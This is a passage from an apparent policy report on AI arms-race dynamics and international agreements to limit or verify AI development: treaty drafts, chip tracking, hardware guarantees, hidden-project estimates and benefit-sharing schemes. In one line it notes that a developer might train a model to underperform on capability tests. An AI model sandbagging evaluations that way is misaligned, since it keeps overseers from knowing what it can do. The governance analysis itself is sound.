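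It is easy to agree that a dangerous technology should be safe first. The harder question is whether people would still agree if China went ahead, and the answer depends on which game they think the two countries are playing:

| How the respondent sees the race | Support a treaty that reliably binds both? | Pause if China has paused? | Pause if China continues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is always better | Yes | Yes | Yes |
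| Trust dilemma | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No | No |
| Deadlock | No | No | No |

A poll that doesn't mention China can combine the first three groups into one majority. Suppose the 64 per cent consists of 24 per cent who think restraint is always better, 25 per cent who see a trust dilemma and 15 per cent who see a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would support a reliable treaty, but only 49 per cent of respondents would want to pause if China had already paused, and only 24 per cent if it had not. A politician who relied on the 64 per cent to justify a unilateral pause could lose most of that support once an opponent pointed out that China had not paused.

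Pollsters would also need to ask how likely people think China is to hold back, since someone who sees a trust dilemma will want a pause only if that seems likely enough.

These polls measure American opinion. To find out whether distrust is mutual, researchers would have to ask Chinese respondents the same questions about the United States. They would also need to protect respondents' anonymity, because people may hesitate to contradict their government on national strategy. The results might show how much freedom the public would give Chinese leaders to compromise, but even a good survey would not reveal what those leaders intend.

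### How much fear of a rival explains

RAND's exercises come closest of the three methods to the decision a government would face. The participants who feared falling behind China were also the ones who wanted to speed up. This fits the claim that fear for the strategic balance drives investment, but it does not establish which came first, since someone who already favoured a hard line towards China might both fear it more and want to accelerate. Some participants favoured an entente, so even a rival's reported decision to race does not persuade everyone to race in return.

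Experiments with language models are better at isolating a cause, because researchers can change a few words and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. The models' shift from negotiating to matching when outcomes become losses is probably the clearest sign in this research that fear of losing ground changes choices, but it is evidence about software rather than people. Surveys can represent a whole population, but the questions about slowing down did not mention a rival.

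A better test of the claim about reinvestment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give officials in a simulated cabinet a fixed income from AI and ask them to divide it between computing power, the armed forces and public services. Half the groups would be told that the rival was speeding up, and the other half that it had verifiably slowed down. Fear of the rival would explain little of the spending if both halves put about the same share into computing power, but a good deal if the groups told of a slowdown spent much more on public services.

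## Proposals to limit AI development and verify the limits

A government can respond to its rival's restraint only if it can tell that the rival is showing restraint. Most detailed proposals to limit AI therefore combine a rule with a way to check that others obey it. The rule might forbid superintelligence, cap the computing power used to train a model, separate military systems from civilian ones, or slow the leading developers down together.

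### What the proposals would restrict

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The statement is short and leaves out the details of a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) supplied many of them in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty and a commentary on each article. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that believes the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe.

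In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a narrower idea, an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognizable.

| | Parties | Limit | Duration | Inspectors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | No superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | None named | None named |
| MIRI draft agreement | United States and China, then other states | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Unlimited, with a review every three years | American, Chinese and coalition staff | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
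| AI cartel | Leading states and companies | Military AI must differ visibly from civilian AI | None stated | Cartel auditors | Loss of access to technology and markets |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could make smaller runs freely. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the proposed maximum of 10²⁴. Companies could still sell access to existing models, but could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training to them. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

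The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping anyone else, another developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. The draft therefore gives only member states access to AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

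If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop attacking once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, but with a written rule about what provokes an attack. The rule might reduce misunderstandings, but a nuclear power that had just lost a data centre might not keep its promise.

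Before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above an agreed level of computing power, a commitment to avoid an AI arms race, and emergency plans that have been tested. States would negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban.

A July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, both favour coordinating the pace of AI development. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they proceed, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

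Companies can start on such a plan before any treaty exists. Slower progress would also give governments more time to bargain while power shifts, which makes war less likely in Powell's model. But evaluators inside a company cannot see a secret government project elsewhere, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no treaty penalty. An agreed pace of progress is also harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because the parties have to agree on how to measure progress.

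### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors could never enforce a general limit on AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are so widespread in the economy and armed forces that inspections would expose too many secrets. Coe and Vaynman found a trade-off between verification and secrecy in earlier arms control, and AI is an extreme case because inspectors who examine a model may learn about every system it supports.

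The cartel would focus on weapons that use AI models rather than on the models themselves. AI tends to make weapons harder to recognize. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins, so a navy could put missiles on an automated cargo vessel and pass it off as a merchant ship. Cartel members might agree to put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on special chips or separate networks, and design it so that auditors can follow its decisions.

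Governments have created such differences before, though usually for other reasons. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground.

Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Armed forces are large customers and could refuse to buy from suppliers that don't meet the standard. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because companies outside it risked losing $600 million a year in sales. Governments can also do some of the work for companies, as customs agencies do in the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds in 86 countries.

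A watermark's main weakness is that it identifies only the systems of those who obey the rule. A state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the watermark out, and auditors would then have to search civilian systems for the weapon, which is the problem the cartel is meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe hope that adopting common standards early would make secret development more expensive. They also accept that the cartel would fail if a member could gain a large advantage by cheating or hide its cheating for long. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive would expect cheating to bring such an advantage, so the proposal suits drones and missiles better than frontier AI.

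### How inspectors would check a limit on training

Verifying a training limit starts with the chips, because advanced AI needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of one of the essential machines. Investigators can trace the buyers through sales records. Under the MIRI draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to put the chips in a declared data centre but could still use them remotely. However, sales records are incomplete, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

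Each government would then give the coalition's technical staff a register of its large clusters, with the location, type and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days in advance. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and watch the destruction of broken ones, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

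Next, inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods. Slow cables between the chips can therefore prevent training while still letting customers use existing models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and repeat a sample of the declared work to check the results. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

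It is harder to check that nobody is using a trained model for forbidden research, since this may look much like any other use. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough for such research to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement becomes less reliable as models do more of their developers' work.

The draft allows each country to be subject to up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and the other side could watch it and search departing vehicles in the meantime. However, the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as its members are the United States and China, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would have to decide how to respond without the evidence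 an inspection might have provided.

Whistleblowers could report what inspectors are not allowed to see. Members would have to protect them from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting. Scher and colleagues considered paying informants but noted that governments might regard this as bribing their citizens to defect.

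Finally, the United States and China would each check the official findings with their own intelligence services and satellites, and both would promise not to hide sites from each other. The technical staff would give both governments everything they learned, so neither would have to trust an international agency's summary.

Scher and colleagues estimate how soon authorities could register clusters of different sizes:

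| H100s or equivalent | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by | Value of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

These are planning estimates, and no country has tried to register its chips on this scale. The timetable also assumes that governments have been tracking large clusters before the treaty takes effect. Data centres that a government has forgotten are easier to find than ones it has hidden, so the dates are a better guide for an honest party than for a dishonest one.

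### Chips that could report on themselves

Resident inspectors are intrusive, and engineers have proposed hardware that would do part of their job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that seals an AI chip and a second processor in a case. The second processor can read the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip. It signs statements about the chip's work with a secret digital key, so outsiders can tell the statements are genuine.

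Devices in a data centre could exchange encrypted records and add up the operations they had contributed to a training run. They could then certify that the total was below the treaty's limit without revealing the exact figure, the data or the code. If somebody tried to open a device's case, the device would erase its key and might also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip.

The owner could also let the device enforce rules. For example, it could block a large training run unless the operator had a current licence, or stop working if it could not confirm that it was near a trusted landmark. It could also require new software every three months to keep running. A group of states could control the rules jointly, and some versions of the proposal would use that control to keep rival powers evenly matched.

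The complete system did not exist when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Some AI chips could already encrypt their work, but not for jobs that involved several chips. Engineers still had to develop a case that could resist a determined state, and governments would need to watch the factories closely enough to trust the devices. A developer might also train a model to perform badly on tests of what it can do, and the owner of a drone might replace the device inside it once a war began. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the system is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

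Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne (one of the designers of these guarantees) and others that developing chip controls would take two to five years if they must withstand a capable state that fears being caught. Less secure versions might take months. Fitting the controls to existing chips might take another one to two years, provided governments already know where the chips are. The whole process would therefore take three to seven years, during which a treaty would depend on people inside data centres.

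### How large could a hidden project be?

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations, and one country declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the rate used for the estimates in the table above, and runs without interruption. If the country's register overstates the number of chips at the site by 1 per cent, the country has 1,000 chips somewhere else. A training run on those chips could pass the cap in under 12 days and reach almost eight times the cap in the 90 days before the register is next updated.

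Breaking the cap would not necessarily produce a dangerous system, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low. The size of a hidden project that matters depends on how much training is dangerous and how long the project can stay secret. The next table gives the number of H100s needed to finish a single run before discovery, on these further assumptions:

- The country already has the chips and a building with enough electricity.
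- Its researchers know how to train the model and need no chips for experiments.
- The chance of discovery begins when training begins.
- Training methods do not improve.

| Time before discovery | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 130 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 2 years | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |

If danger begins at 10²⁶ operations, a secret project could reach that threshold in a year with about 3,200 chips. The chips would cost $100 million at 2025 prices and draw a little over 2 megawatts before cooling. Smugglers may already have brought at least 30 times that many into China. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000, so a site with 3,200 might escape detection. If danger begins only at 10²⁷, the project would need 32,000 chips and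 be much harder to hide.

A secret AI project may be easier to detect through its workers than through its chips. Suppose each worker has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project during the year, independently of the others. With 50 workers, the chance that at least one reports it is about 39 per cent. With 200, it is about 87 per cent. A government can reduce the risk by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them little. It can also keep the team small, but a small team will have more trouble building and running the site.

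These odds also affect how much a rival can infer from an absence of reports. Suppose it begins with 70 per cent confidence that the other country is complying. After a year without a report, its confidence should rise to about 95 per cent if a secret project would need 200 people, but only to 79 per cent if it would need 50. In the trust dilemma with the most severe penalty for holding back alone, a state needed 93 per cent confidence to hold back. Verification could therefore support restraint in the first case but not in the second.

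### When training becomes cheaper

A fixed cap becomes weaker as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 3,200-chip project would need only about 120 chips after three years. Satellites would not be able to detect it, and eventually people could train dangerous models on ordinary consumer computers.

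The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. If they slowed the improvement to 30 per cent a year, the hidden project would still need about 1,400 chips after three years. In this example, a treaty that capped only training would soon be much weaker than one that also restricted research.

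Research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and suggest interviewing researchers, tracking their job changes and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. This might expose a large programme, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a completely different approach to AI without attracting attention. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

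The draft would let the technical staff lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but either power could veto the change after 30 days. Each reduction would bring more owners under inspection, including some who had bought their chips legally and had not changed how they used them.

### Secrets and breakout

If a treaty limits all large training runs, inspectors don't have to distinguish civilian models from military ones, but they still have to enter places where governments keep secrets. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have computing clusters above the limit of 16 H100s, and the draft treaty allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at these sites. This makes the treaty easier for governments to sign, but it also gives them an obvious place to cheat.

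Before an approved training run, a company would have to show inspectors all its code and data, but the inspectors could not take copies. The company could use only methods on an approved list, so its code should contain few new ideas worth stealing, though its data may be more sensitive. The technical staff would also have to share what they learn with the United States and China, so a third country would have reason to worry that its companies' secrets will reach both powers.

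A country could also abandon the treaty openly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Under the draft's dispute procedure, a country has five days to explain itself and then, once the council orders a challenge inspection, 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Even if the council decided instantly, half the run could be over before inspectors entered. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and remove its large clusters, but this rule would not stop a government that had decided to ignore the treaty.

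Scher and colleagues mention several ways to slow breakout. The two powers could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, require several states to renew the licences of new chips, or move important data centres to third countries. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would slow breakout even more, since a country might then need a decade or more to start again. Scher and colleagues rejected this in their draft because it would sacrifice the safe uses of existing AI, and they rely on inspections and the threat of force instead. But governments are unlikely to let a rival shut down their chips if they expect to need them in a war.

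### The case against any limit

Opponents can cite drawbacks that Scher and colleagues concede. Their treaty would delay useful advances in AI, possibly for decades, give up the American lead, hurt industry and investors, and risk leaking sensitive information. People who think advanced AI would soon find new medicines will count the deaths those medicines could have prevented as a harm of the treaty.

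Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that governments spend heavily to reduce much smaller risks. But in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, most respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent, even if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, or thinks superintelligence is a century away, could accept the reasoning and still reject the treaty.

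Another objection is that societies normally adapt to dangerous technology by building defences. Supporters of this approach, which they call defensive acceleration, want governments to invest in vaccines and secure software instead of restricting AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues in reply that some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. Even where defences eventually succeed, attackers may have the new tools first. This is a good reason to doubt that defences will be enough, but it does not show that a treaty would work better, since a state that secretly continued its AI project would face opponents who had slowed their own defensive research.

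Some researchers hope that advanced AI will work out how to make later systems safe. If so, a halt would stop the most useful safety work. Scher and colleagues doubt this approach would work because the first systems able to help might already be hard to control. Kreps's case for reaching AGI sooner is also an argument against a halt.

The limits could also threaten liberty, because a government that tracks researchers, registers computers and decides which ideas people may publish could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues think the alternative is worse, because superintelligence might put between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This judgment also depends on whether superintelligence is near. Someone who thinks it is not would see a real danger in the new powers and only a speculative one in the tyranny they are supposed to prevent.

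Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three alternatives: a US national project to dominate AI, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt, medium under light regulation, and high under a national project or mutual threats of sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control as low only under a halt. These ratings are their own judgements and assume that governments successfully enforce the halt. If one power cheated and the other found out late, the risk of war could be as high as under mutual threats of sabotage.

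Scher and colleagues argue that waiting until the danger is clearer, as opponents may prefer, makes control harder. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, they say, governments have to police the use of such models as well as their training. By then there will also be more chips to find, and perhaps secret state data centres.

Barnett and Scher suggest a compromise in which governments build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development, before they agree on whether to use it. A government that doubts the danger could support this as insurance. But an Off Switch requires much the same inspections and chip registers as a halt would, so rivals would have to expose many of their secrets before agreeing to any limits on AI development.

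## Proposals to share the gains or preserve the balance of power

A limit on AI requires each state to give something up, and inspections can only show whether its rival has done the same. Some proposals would also give states something in return. A government might accept limits in exchange for money or technology, and it would have less reason to fear losing the race if the winner had to share its gains. But the winner may become strong enough to break its promises.

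### Money, access and the ability to build

What a state shares affects how much it strengthens the recipient. Money can be spent on anything, so even aid for hospitals may help an army. A government that receives $10 billion for hospitals can move $10 billion of its own hospital budget to AI, although it still has to find someone who will sell it the chips.

A state can instead give others access to an AI system that runs in its own data centres. It can then watch for misuse, slow the service, or offer an older model. It can also cut the recipient off, and would probably do so in a crisis, so access adds little to the recipient's strength in a war against the provider.

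The ability to build AI comes from chips, training methods, skilled engineers and the weights of trained models (the numbers that store what a model has learned). A country that receives these keeps most of them even if relations break down, and can use them for weapons.

The benefits that a rival would trust most are therefore the ones that strengthen it most. A service that the provider can withdraw is a poor reward for permanently giving up an AI programme, while a gift that it can't withdraw may arm an enemy. The main proposals deal with this problem in different ways:

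| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What the parties give up | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The company that wins | Good causes | Part of any enormous profit | Courts |
| Technology for restraint | The leading state | The lagging state | The laggard stops pursuing the most powerful AI | Each state, by threatening to race |
| Chips for Peace | Leading members of a coalition | Other members | Unregulated development of advanced AI | The coalition, by withholding benefits |
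| Frontier AI Collaborative | Member states and development funds | Members, especially poorer ones | Possibly some military AI | The organisation, by refusing access |
| Balance of power guarantees | Whichever state is ahead | Its rivals | The chance to dominate | Devices on chips, and the threat of retaliation |

### How a transfer could change the game

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, but suppose that a state that holds back alone gets −4 instead of 0, because its rival can then coerce it:

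| No transfer | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −4, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, −4 | 1, 1 |

Each state races regardless of what it expects the other to do. Suppose both promise that the winner will pay the loser 3. If both race, each is as likely to pay as to receive, so the expected payoff is still 1.

| Winner pays 3 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −1, 9 |
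| **A races** | 9, −1 | 1, 1 |

A state that expects its rival to hold back now gets 10 by holding back too and only 9 by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing, so the game has become a trust dilemma. Holding back is the better choice if a state is more than 67 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. A payment of 4 would reduce the required confidence to 33 per cent, and a payment above 5 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

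But suppose the winner owes the 3 in ten yearly instalments and is strong enough to stop paying after two years. A state that races alone then pays 0.6 and keeps 11.4, which is more than the 10 it would get from restraint. Both states foresee this, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. To prevent it, the payments would have to last at least seven years. Each state could deposit the money with a third country in advance, but a winner with a decisive advantage might take its deposit back.

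It also matters who pays the loser. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two blocs that have agreed to restrain AI. Each bloc values the agreement at 1, and counts both defeat and catastrophe as 0. If one bloc breaks the agreement, the other does too, and they race. The bloc that breaks it first can expect

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (its chance of winning)

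If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as the first bloc to break it would have less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. At 70 per cent, breaking the agreement has an expected value of about 0.95, so the bloc keeps to it.

Suppose that an outside donor guarantees the loser 0.4. A bloc considering a breach might lose the race, so the guarantee raises its expected payoff from racing to 1.05 and the agreement fails. If the 0.4 comes from the winner instead, the expected payoff from racing falls to 0.80 and the agreement becomes stronger. In this model, making defeat less painful encourages restraint only if it also makes victory less attractive. The model of Roussel and colleagues gave a more favourable result because states that pause are still competing, so a softer defeat makes pausing more attractive too.

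### A pledge by companies

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a pledge by AI companies to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. The pledge costs a company little today because it takes effect only if the company earns such profits.

O'Keefe and his colleagues wanted the windfall clause to spread the wealth from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack found in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that the pledge could also make a race safer. They added it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams sacrifice safety for speed. In that model, a leader who is ahead by Δ can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

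Under the clause, the winner donates a share τ of its prize. Companies regard a donation as less valuable than keeping the money, and d measures how much less. If d is 0 they like it just as well, and if d is 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster. The prize is then worth 1 − τd to the winner, and enmity falls to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Enmity falls because the donated share goes to the same causes whoever wins, so there is less to fight over.

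In a race with full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 sets its safety at 0.3 if there is no clause, and its expected payoff is 0.3. If everyone pledges half the prize and d is 0.4, effective enmity falls to about 0.63. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.48, and its expected payoff rises to 0.38 even though it gives away half the prize. With a pledge of 80 per cent, the leader can choose complete safety. Its expected payoff is then 0.68, and the laggard's is 0.48, up from 0 without a clause.

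Companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. Suppose they must decide before they know who is ahead, but will learn everyone's capabilities during the race. With two companies, moderate enmity (e = 0.5) and a maximum capability of 2, each gains from pledging the whole prize if d is below about 0.42. With five companies and full enmity, they gain even if d is as high as 0.93. The pledge would bind only if every competitor signed, so no company could stay out while the others were bound.

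Bova and colleagues call the clause highly credible because companies rarely gain by abandoning it once they learn who is ahead, but this argument covers only the period before somebody wins. In the example with the 80 per cent pledge, a winner that keeps everything gets 1 instead of 0.68. Bova and colleagues recognise that a company might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If the laggard expects the leader to break its promise, it will cut corners again, and the leader's safety will fall back to 0.3.

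A court may be able to enforce a company's pledge, but it could not force a superpower to pay. The clause also does little to reassure a state that fears conquest, since a rival could donate most of its profits to medical research and still dominate it.

### Technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could prevent a race to transformative AI. They define transformative AI loosely as a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation.

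In their model, a leading state and a lagging state decide each round whether to fund research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches transformative AI. It then benefits in every later round, while the other state is made worse off.

Under the bargain, whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard does no research of its own. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends permanently and both act as they would have without it, which often means a race. Both states benefit from the deal because only one pays for research and causes accidents, and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

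Whether the leader and the laggard both accept the deal depends on how far apart they are. In one numerical example, it works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that, without a deal, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. When they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind may give up without any deal.

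The Goldilocks effect gives both sides a reason to speed up before negotiations begin. A laggard that is three discoveries behind would want to get close enough that the leader takes it seriously, and the leader would want to pull far enough ahead that it no longer needs to share.

Lower stakes can also prevent a bargain. If the harm from losing in the example falls from 4 to 1 per round, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it has too little to fear from a race. A scheme that made defeat less painful could therefore remove the leader's reason to share gains in exchange for the laggard's restraint.

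In this model, sharing technology has an advantage over paying cash. If the leader pays cash and shares no discoveries, the gap widens until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume research just before that point. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal collapses. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible. Cash works in some cases, including a few where technology doesn't, for example when discoveries come so slowly that the payments would last a very long time.

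Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one side cannot observe the other. A laggard that can do research in secret sometimes cheats, but not if transformative AI is far off or accidents are very damaging. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. These deals hold for some values of the model's parameters, but a run of failed research may leave an honest leader with nothing to share, and the laggard will think the leader has cheated.

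A great power would probably find the final step hardest to accept. At that point in the model, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and does not share the last discovery, and the laggard has no further moves. A state that believes coming second would threaten its independence would be giving up its only means of preventing that outcome. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that, when giving up technology, minor powers under another state's nuclear protection will take risks that major powers would not. Their bargain therefore suits a country such as South Korea better than China.

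The shared technology might also help the recipient build what it has promised not to build. Studies cited by Stafford and Trager found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although one also found that membership of the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. AI is so general-purpose that it is even harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts than nuclear technology. A leader could instead share narrow medical models or tools for cyber defence, but these would be worth less to the laggard.

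### Coalitions and joint laboratories

O'Keefe's later proposal, "Chips for Peace", would extend the exchange to a coalition of states, probably led by the United States. Members would regulate advanced AI at home and prevent dangerous systems from spreading. They would share in the benefits of AI to compensate for the burden of regulation. The United States and its partners control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could reward members with chips and withhold chips from other states. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of civilian nuclear aid.

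Such a coalition offers a good deal to countries that want AI but cannot build the best systems themselves. It does much less to ease the rivalry between the two leading powers. If China stayed outside, it might see the coalition as an alliance to hold it back, and a joint refusal to sell it chips would confirm that view.

States could also develop AI together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them. One model is Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. The Collaborative could adapt AI to languages and needs that companies neglect, and charge poorer members less.

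More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggest that it could offer access in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with its own advanced AI might also make it less dangerous for either great power to fall behind. But the coalition would need systems close to the frontier, and few governments could match what the leading American companies spend.

Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a powerful general-purpose system is valuable to members partly because it can do many things, some of which are dangerous. They warn that a member might copy the model's weights or train a cheaper imitation on its answers. They add that poor countries need electricity, training and local businesses before they can benefit much from access, so the Collaborative might be an ineffective form of aid.

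Ho and colleagues also propose a narrower AI Safety Project, modelled on international scientific collaborations such as the physics laboratory CERN. It would give researchers computing power and advanced models so they could study how to prevent accidents and misuse. Rivals should find this easier to accept, since safety research gives neither side much of a military lead. However, companies might not let the project examine their best models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

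A more radical version would put all frontier AI development in one international project, as the Baruch Plan would have done with dangerous nuclear work. Aarne and Petrie call this a significant political ask, but think something close to it might grow out of arrangements for sharing models. States would then have no separate frontier programmes to race with, provided inspectors could confirm that nobody was running a secret one. But members would have to agree on who controlled the project, and a country hosting its data centres could seize them. Spreading the data centres among members would reduce that danger. A member that left would still take its scientists and what they had learned, so any race that followed could start from a much more advanced point.

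### Balance of power guarantees

Aarne and Petrie look for ways to stop any major state from getting far ahead in AI. They call these balance of power guarantees, and several rely on the sealed devices that could check or restrict what an AI chip does.

States could cap the size of models or the computing power used to train them. Aarne and Petrie consider this relatively feasible, though better algorithms would weaken the cap. A state with more chips could also improve its algorithms faster by using the chips to run AI systems that do research. Limiting each country's total computing power would slow this, and ordinary tracking of chips would be enough to verify compliance. A cap on what models can do would address the danger more directly, but states would need tests that a determined developer could not cheat.

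States could agree that the leader must share its best models. In principle, the devices could block a new model from running until other states had received it, but the parties would need a trusted intermediary to handle the exchange. Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, and the leader might charge a reasonable market price for the models.

The recipient would run the model on its own chips. The devices would stop the recipient from copying the weights or removing the model's safeguards, but the provider could not withdraw the model or see how it was used. This is a clever but partial answer to the problem that useful gifts are either revocable or dangerous, because the recipient could still use the model in private to plan a war unless the safeguards prevented it.

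Equal access to models would not make states equally strong. By Segal's figures for computing capacity, the United States could run five copies of a shared model for every one China could run.

**Vetoes.** The simplest veto would let each bloc disable much of the other's computing power by refusing to renew the chips' operating licences. A more precise version would block only training runs that advanced the frontier, or much wider use of existing models, but it would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. They intend it to give the bloc that is behind enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share, and they compare it to a less explosive form of mutual assured AI malfunction.

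A veto over all computing power would also let any bloc blackmail its rivals by threatening to shut down their AI over an unrelated dispute. With three blocs and majority rule, two could combine to make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow small computations, as well as uses the parties had already approved, so that a veto would stop new research without disrupting hospitals or banks. They expect this to be technically very difficult in early versions.

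**Military limits.** States might agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their present size, for instance by not building huge fleets of drones. Inspectors could check compliance without special chips, and the limit would preserve the military balance if AI needed new hardware to be useful in war. Aarne and Petrie doubt that AI would always need new hardware. It might improve strategy, cyberattacks or persuasion without new weapons, and a country could convert civilian drones to military use. The limit also might not preserve the balance for long if one country's economy grew far larger than the other's.

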